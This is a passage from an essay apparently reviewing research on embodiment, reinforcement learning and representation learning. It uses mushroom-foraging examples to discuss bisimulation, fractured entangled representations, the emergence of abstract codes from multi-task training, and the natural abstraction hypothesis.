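Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, approach the first two rows through enactive theories, which treat perception as something an organism does by moving around rather than a picture it builds inside its head. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether its standards of success come from the system itself. In their view, an image classifier meets neither condition, because people supply both the labels and the standard. A reinforcement learning agent does evaluate its behaviour, since it can learn from delayed rewards whether a whole course of action was good, but its standard still comes from people because engineers write the reward.

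Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, but he and Rafiee think it falls far short. They accept that some agents generate their own rewards, for example when they get better at predicting the world. But an organism succeeds or fails by standards that come from its need to stay alive, and they know of no artificial agent with such standards. They also object that reinforcement learning usually treats perception as a step before action, and the body as an engineering detail.

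Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, make a similar argument from neuroscience. An animal has to regulate needs such as energy and temperature, so it can tell whether an outcome was good or bad without any external reward. They also note that children learn how objects behave by handling them and attach words to this knowledge later, whereas engineers often build a robot's controller on top of a language model. Brains also don't start from random weights. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position, can show organised activity before an animal has explored anywhere.

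Both papers are mainly arguments about how artificial systems should learn. Pezzulo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what would count as a body or self-maintenance for a program, so their proposal can't be tested yet.

Choosing one's own data can help, as it did for the students who found a rule by picking which figures to ask about, but it can also do harm. Suppose the first spotted mushroom a forager eats makes her ill, and she avoids spotted ones from then on. If smell is what indicates poison and half of the spotted mushrooms are harmless, she will never find out, because she never eats another one. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of all the mushrooms would not get stuck this way. Reinforcement learning agents can get stuck, which is why their designers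 usually make them explore.

The forager gets stuck partly because of the kind of feedback she receives. A label gives the right answer whatever the network said, and the gradient then shows how each weight contributed to the error. A reward concerns only the action the agent took, and may arrive many steps later. A common rule for assigning the credit is

change in a weight ∝ (reward − expected reward) × gradient of log p(action taken)

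If an agent expected a reward of 2, the rule makes the action it took more probable after a reward of 5 and less probable after a reward of 1. In neither case does the agent learn what another action would have brought. It is much less clear how brains assign credit, and Pezzulo and colleagues caution that the methods that work for networks may not carry over to biology.

Some real mistakes also do far more harm than others. Suppose eating a harmless mushroom is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth -99, and leaving a mushroom alone is worth 0. Eating is then better on average only if the chance of poison is below 1%. The table shows what happens when a code merges two equally common kinds of mushroom with different chances of being poisonous.

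| Chances of poison | Rise in log loss | Benefit lost per mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| 0.1% and 2% | 0.008 bits | 0.45 |

The forager should leave both mushrooms in the first row alone, so she loses nothing by treating them as the same, though doing so would greatly increase a network's log loss. In the second row, she should eat one and not the other, but treating them as the same would barely increase the log loss, so training would put little pressure on a network with limited capacity to keep the distinction. This difference is not fundamental, because engineers can make a loss function penalize some errors more than others, but they rarely reproduce the way an animal's worst mistakes end its learning.

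### When two situations are the same for an agent

Label probabilities are not enough to define an agent's partition, because its actions also affect what it meets next. Two states s and s′ belong to the same cell when, for every action a and every cell C,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(next state in C | s, a) = P(next state in C | s′, a)

where r is the expected reward. In words, the same actions bring the same rewards and lead to the same cells with the same probabilities. Researchers call this relation bisimulation. It resembles the causal states of a sequence model, except that the futures have to match under every action the agent could take.

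The definition refers to the cells it defines, but we can still compute them. We start with all the states in one cell and separate any that differ in their rewards. Then we separate any that lead to different cells, and repeat this step until nothing changes.

Suppose a forager can be in one of four patches of woodland. Picking mushrooms ends the trip, and walking to the next patch subtracts 1 from the forager's reward.

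| Patch | Reward for picking | Walking leads to | Best total from here | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 4 | Pine | 4 | Pick |
| Birch | 3 | Pine | 3 | Pick |
| Pine | 0 | Oak | 3 | Walk |
| Fir | 0 | Birch | 2 | Walk |

Oak and birch offer different rewards from each other and from the other two patches, so each needs its own cell. Pine and fir offer the same immediate rewards, but walking from pine leads to the oaks and walking from fir leads to the birches. Because oak and birch are in different cells, pine and fir must be too. Bisimulation therefore needs four cells.

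Choosing the best action requires only two cells. A forager who picks under oak and birch and walks on from pine and fir does as well as possible without telling oak from birch or pine from fir. Predicting the best total requires three cells, one of which contains both birch and pine, because they have the same total even though they call for different actions. A network that has to output both the action and the total, as many reinforcement learning agents do, needs all four cells again.

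The two-cell code has a weakness that shows up only when something changes. If deer eat all the mushrooms under the birches, the best plan there is to walk to the oaks by way of the pines, for a total of 2. A forager who can't tell birch from oak can't change what she does in one without changing it in the other. How much an agent ought to distinguish thus depends on how likely its rewards are to change. (In practice exact bisimulation is often too strict, because a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two states.)

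### Networks that explore and networks that look

The ideal experiment would train two networks that differ only in whether they act. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) ran a partial version of this experiment. They trained three networks on images from a simulated maze with several kinds of door, including some that needed a key and some that led to the next level. All three networks had the same layers between the image and a 256-unit code.

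The first network was an agent that moved through the maze. It got no reward for opening doors or finishing levels. Instead, a separate network predicted what the agent would encode next and inferred which action it had just taken, and the agent earned a reward when these guesses were wrong. This encouraged it to enter new rooms. The second network, an autoencoder, learned to compress the images and reconstruct them. The third learned to name the objects in them. The second and third networks received, in random order, images that a trained agent had collected.

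The agent's code was sparse, with about 8 of the 256 units active for a typical image. To find an object in it, Clay and colleagues took a few labelled images, noted which pairs of units were active together, and kept the ten most consistent pairs. A new image counted as showing the object if enough of those pairs were active. One labelled example could be sufficient. Nobody had taught the agent about doors, but its code made kinds of door easy to find. This is plausible because a door to the next level leads to many new views.

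It is less clear that acting was responsible. The agent differed from the other two networks in its objective as well as its ability to move. A better control would be a network that learned from a recording of the agent's images, actions and rewards, like the kitten that another kitten carried around in a basket. The reading method also suits sparse codes, and Clay and colleagues adjusted their definition of "active" partly to help the other two networks, whose codes were denser. The method is also a kind of probe, so it can't show that the agent used these distinctions to decide where to go.

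*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) reports an advantage for embodied networks in a quite different task, counting up to ten objects. They did better than vision-only networks, whether trained on all the data or on 10% of it. Giving the vision-only networks a sequence of images instead of a single one made almost no difference, so the advantage probably didn't come just from seeing more pictures.

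The paper also compared how the networks arranged the numbers. In embodied networks with visual layers pretrained on other images, the numbers lay roughly along a line. In the vision-only networks, they formed a distorted U. A U can still keep all ten numbers apart, so the two codes may have had the same cells and differed only in geometry. Both shapes were seen in plots made with principal component analysis. Lampinen and colleagues showed that this method can hide features a network uses.

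Networks that have never moved may also develop features that are useful for moving. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses artificial networks to study how the brain might detect where a person can walk, such as through a doorway. It starts from the observation that units in image-recognition networks often predict activity in the visual cortex of mammals. This is some reason to doubt that such features require action, but only a weak one, because two systems can respond alike without both using the response to guide movement.

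### What text carries over from practice

Even a language model that learns only from text, seemingly the clearest case of learning without acting, depends on what people learned by acting. The people who wrote about mushrooms had picked them, cooked them and sometimes been poisoned by them, and that experience shaped which words they used and what they said next. A model that treated death caps and field mushrooms alike would make bad predictions about recipes and hospital reports, so to predict the text well it has to learn a distinction that people first needed for eating.

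*Language writ large* makes a similar reply. It holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects people's words to things in the world, but suggests that some of the models' apparent depth may come from constraints within human language that a model can draw on once it has learned from enough of it.

*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study in which a different Xu and colleagues used language models to help separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, this team's results suggest that models struggle to judge how strongly a single word relates to the senses and to movement, which people rate on a numerical scale, for example from 0 to 5. If text carried over everything that matters,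 models should know as much about how things feel and move as about anything else.

The gap may not be permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings, without any touching or tasting, improved the models' judgements considerably. Either the models already had the information and learned to express it, or a fairly small number of human ratings was enough to supply it. Either way, a model's poor ratings are weak evidence that it merges the things in question, because they measure its answers and not its internal code.

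*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a sensible approach to the wider dispute. If researchers can find no measurable difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the questions they are asking. The paper leaves the matter open.

I would expect — and here the argument rests on what people bother to write down — 

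text to be poorest in the distinctions that nobody needs to put into words. Pezzulo and colleagues use the example of asking a robot to pass a fragile cup. A text model can learn that "fragile" goes with "careful" and "broken". How hard to grip the cup is another matter, because people learn this with their hands and seldom describe it.

Rafiee and Sutton borrow a related example about traffic lights. A system that has only watched them can predict that red follows yellow, but has no other knowledge to use when the light breaks. The example is a stronger objection to a model trained on video than to one trained on text, since people have written a good deal about what to do at a broken traffic light.

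### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two learners may make the same distinctions in their outputs but build them differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so we can see what the unit contributes.

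The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The program made altered copies of the parents' networks, changing weights and occasionally adding units. Nobody had set out to produce the skull. To get the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into layers, gave the same architecture new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to output the same colours.

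Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetric patterns appeared early and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the two sides matched only at the output, and the hidden units showed a patchwork of shapes that mostly didn't resemble parts of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others.

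The task partition helps to say what is at stake. In a perfectly symmetrical picture, the pixels at x = 0.4 and x = −0.4 need the same colour if they are at the same height. A unit that computes exp(−x²) outputs about 0.85 for both, and so merges them at once. A layer that keeps left and right apart until the end makes an excess distinction, and has to learn each side's colours separately. (The real skull is slightly lopsided, so even the evolved network has to keep some information about the side.)

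Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye and left the rest of the skull intact. In the other network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. They argue that a network like the evolved one should learn a new face more easily, since learning also changes weights. This is plausible, but the experiment does not measure how quickly either network learns one.

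This evidence doesn't show that gradient descent caused the difference, because the networks also differed in other ways. People chose the evolved network's parents, and people tend to like symmetry. The evolved network grew from a small one, and its ancestors produced symmetric images before anything resembling a face. The gradient-trained network had a fixed target and a fixed size from the start. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley that separates some of these factors. When the same evolutionary method had to reproduce a fixed Picbreeder image without human selection, it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target or the absence of human choices explains the difference more than the gradient does.

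The main comparison also concerns a single image, though Kumar and colleagues analyse two others. Their evidence about large models is weaker. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that it had separate mechanisms for adding different things. It could also have had one mechanism that received unreliable inputs, and only intervening on the model could distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they point out that this doesn't show what happens inside it either.

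### One task or many

Kumar and colleagues wonder whether a network that had to draw many different skulls would discover that skulls are symmetrical. Researchers can test the effect of additional tasks by adding more labels, without having to evolve a network.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, did something close to this. A first network scrambled five underlying variables into a code with nearly 200 dimensions. A second network then learned to answer yes/no questions about these inputs. Each answer depended on which side of a randomly placed flat boundary the input fell in the space of the five variables, so most questions involved several variables.

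With one question, activity in the last hidden layer collapsed almost to a line and kept little besides the answer. With two, it formed a roughly flat sheet. Once there were at least as many questions as variables, the layer recovered all five variables in an arrangement that Johnston and Fusi call abstract. They tested for abstraction by training a readout on one half of the input range and trying it on the other. The network developed similar codes when it learned by reinforcement instead of from labels, which suggests that the number of questions matters more here than whether the network acts.

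Smell and colour show what "abstract" means. Suppose a layer places the four kinds of mushroom at the corners of a square. The step from odourless to smelly is then the same for red mushrooms as for white ones, so a readout that has learned about smell from red mushrooms also works on white ones. If each kind instead has its own unit, the step involves one pair of units for red mushrooms and another pair for white ones. These two steps are at right angles, so what the readout learned from red mushrooms is useless for white ones. The two codes differ greatly in how well they generalize, even though both have exactly four cells, with no merging errors and no excess distinctions.

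Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove that the first arrangement is the best one under certain conditions. The network has one hidden layer and minimises squared error plus a small penalty on its weights. Each input has d labels of +1 or −1, and all combinations of labels are equally common. If the inputs are uncorrelated, then at every global minimum of this loss the similarity of two inputs in the hidden layer is

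Kᵢⱼ = b(d + yᵢ · yⱼ)

where yᵢ is the list of labels for input i and b is a positive constant. For smell and colour, d is 2. Two mushrooms that agree on both labels have a similarity of 4b, two that agree on one have 2b, and two that agree on neither have 0. Those are the similarities between the corners of a square.

The formula also implies that mushrooms with the same labels share a single point, as in neural collapse. The proof requires at least 2d hidden units, and it can fail when the inputs vary more along directions unrelated to the labels than along directions that predict them. It also assumes that the labels are the underlying variables themselves, whereas Johnston and Fusi used random mixtures of them.

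An animal uses one brain to feed, flee and find its way home, so on this account its many needs would favour an abstract code. But a network can get the same benefit from training on many labels for a fixed set of photographs. An engineer has to supply varied tasks, and acting in a complicated world is only one way to get them.

### Would different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The differences between learners may matter less than they seem to, because learning from the same world leads them towards the same concepts. Wang and colleagues connect their theorem to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks with different designs often converge on similar representations. In their theorem, networks with different kinds of unit end up with the same geometry, even though their individual units respond quite differently.

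However, those networks converge because they share a task. If one network learns smell and colour and another learns smell and spots, the theorem predicts two different squares, the first merging spotted mushrooms with plain ones and the second merging red with white. So the result gives reason to expect convergence only between learners with similar objectives. Pezzulo and colleagues allow that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some subjects, such as space, which matters for almost any task involving objects.

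According to the more general natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain summaries regardless of who makes them. Roughly, a summary is natural if the parts of a system are nearly independent once one knows it, and if one can work it out from almost any reasonably large sample of the parts. A mushroom's species is an example. Once a forager knows a species well, examining one specimen tells her little more about the next, and she could have learned about the species from any decent basketful. A chemist and a cook would both have reason to classify mushrooms by species, even if they had never met.

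The standard objection is that a summary is always a summary for some purpose. Pressure, volume and temperature predict almost everything useful about how a gas will behave, but almost nothing about where one particular molecule is. Someone who cared only about that molecule would group the states of the gas completely differently. The usual reply is that the molecule's path is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict its later position any better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow. This is a good reply, but it depends on the precision of the observer's measurements, so what counts as natural still depends partly on the observer.

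Counting the possible answers for the eight mushrooms makes the objection exact. There are 256 ways to answer a yes/no question about them, and a two-cell code is sufficient for exactly four: yes to everything, no to everything, and the division itself with either side as "yes". This holds whether the code divides the mushrooms by smell or puts three chosen at random in one cell and the remaining five in the other. If every possible question counted equally, no two-cell code would be more useful than any other. Smell is a better concept only because the questions that arise, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, tend to depend on it.

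Defenders of natural abstractions can accept this and say that the world, not the observer, determines which questions tend to arise. Learners with very different final goals often need the same things, such as food, energy or a route past an obstacle. A learner that doesn't know in advance what it will need has a reason to keep distinctions useful for many purposes, like the forager who can tell oak from birch before the deer arrive. Learners can also get around the limits of their senses, as people do when they build thermal cameras.

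But no learner can keep every useful distinction, and there may be far more natural summaries than one learner can store. A tick and a zoologist live in the same world but need different summaries of it. The summaries a learner picks up depend on what it needs to do, and sharing a world with other learners guarantees only that it could learn theirs. One could measure how much this matters by training agents with different senses and rewards in the same simulated forest, then checking which mushrooms each agent treats alike.
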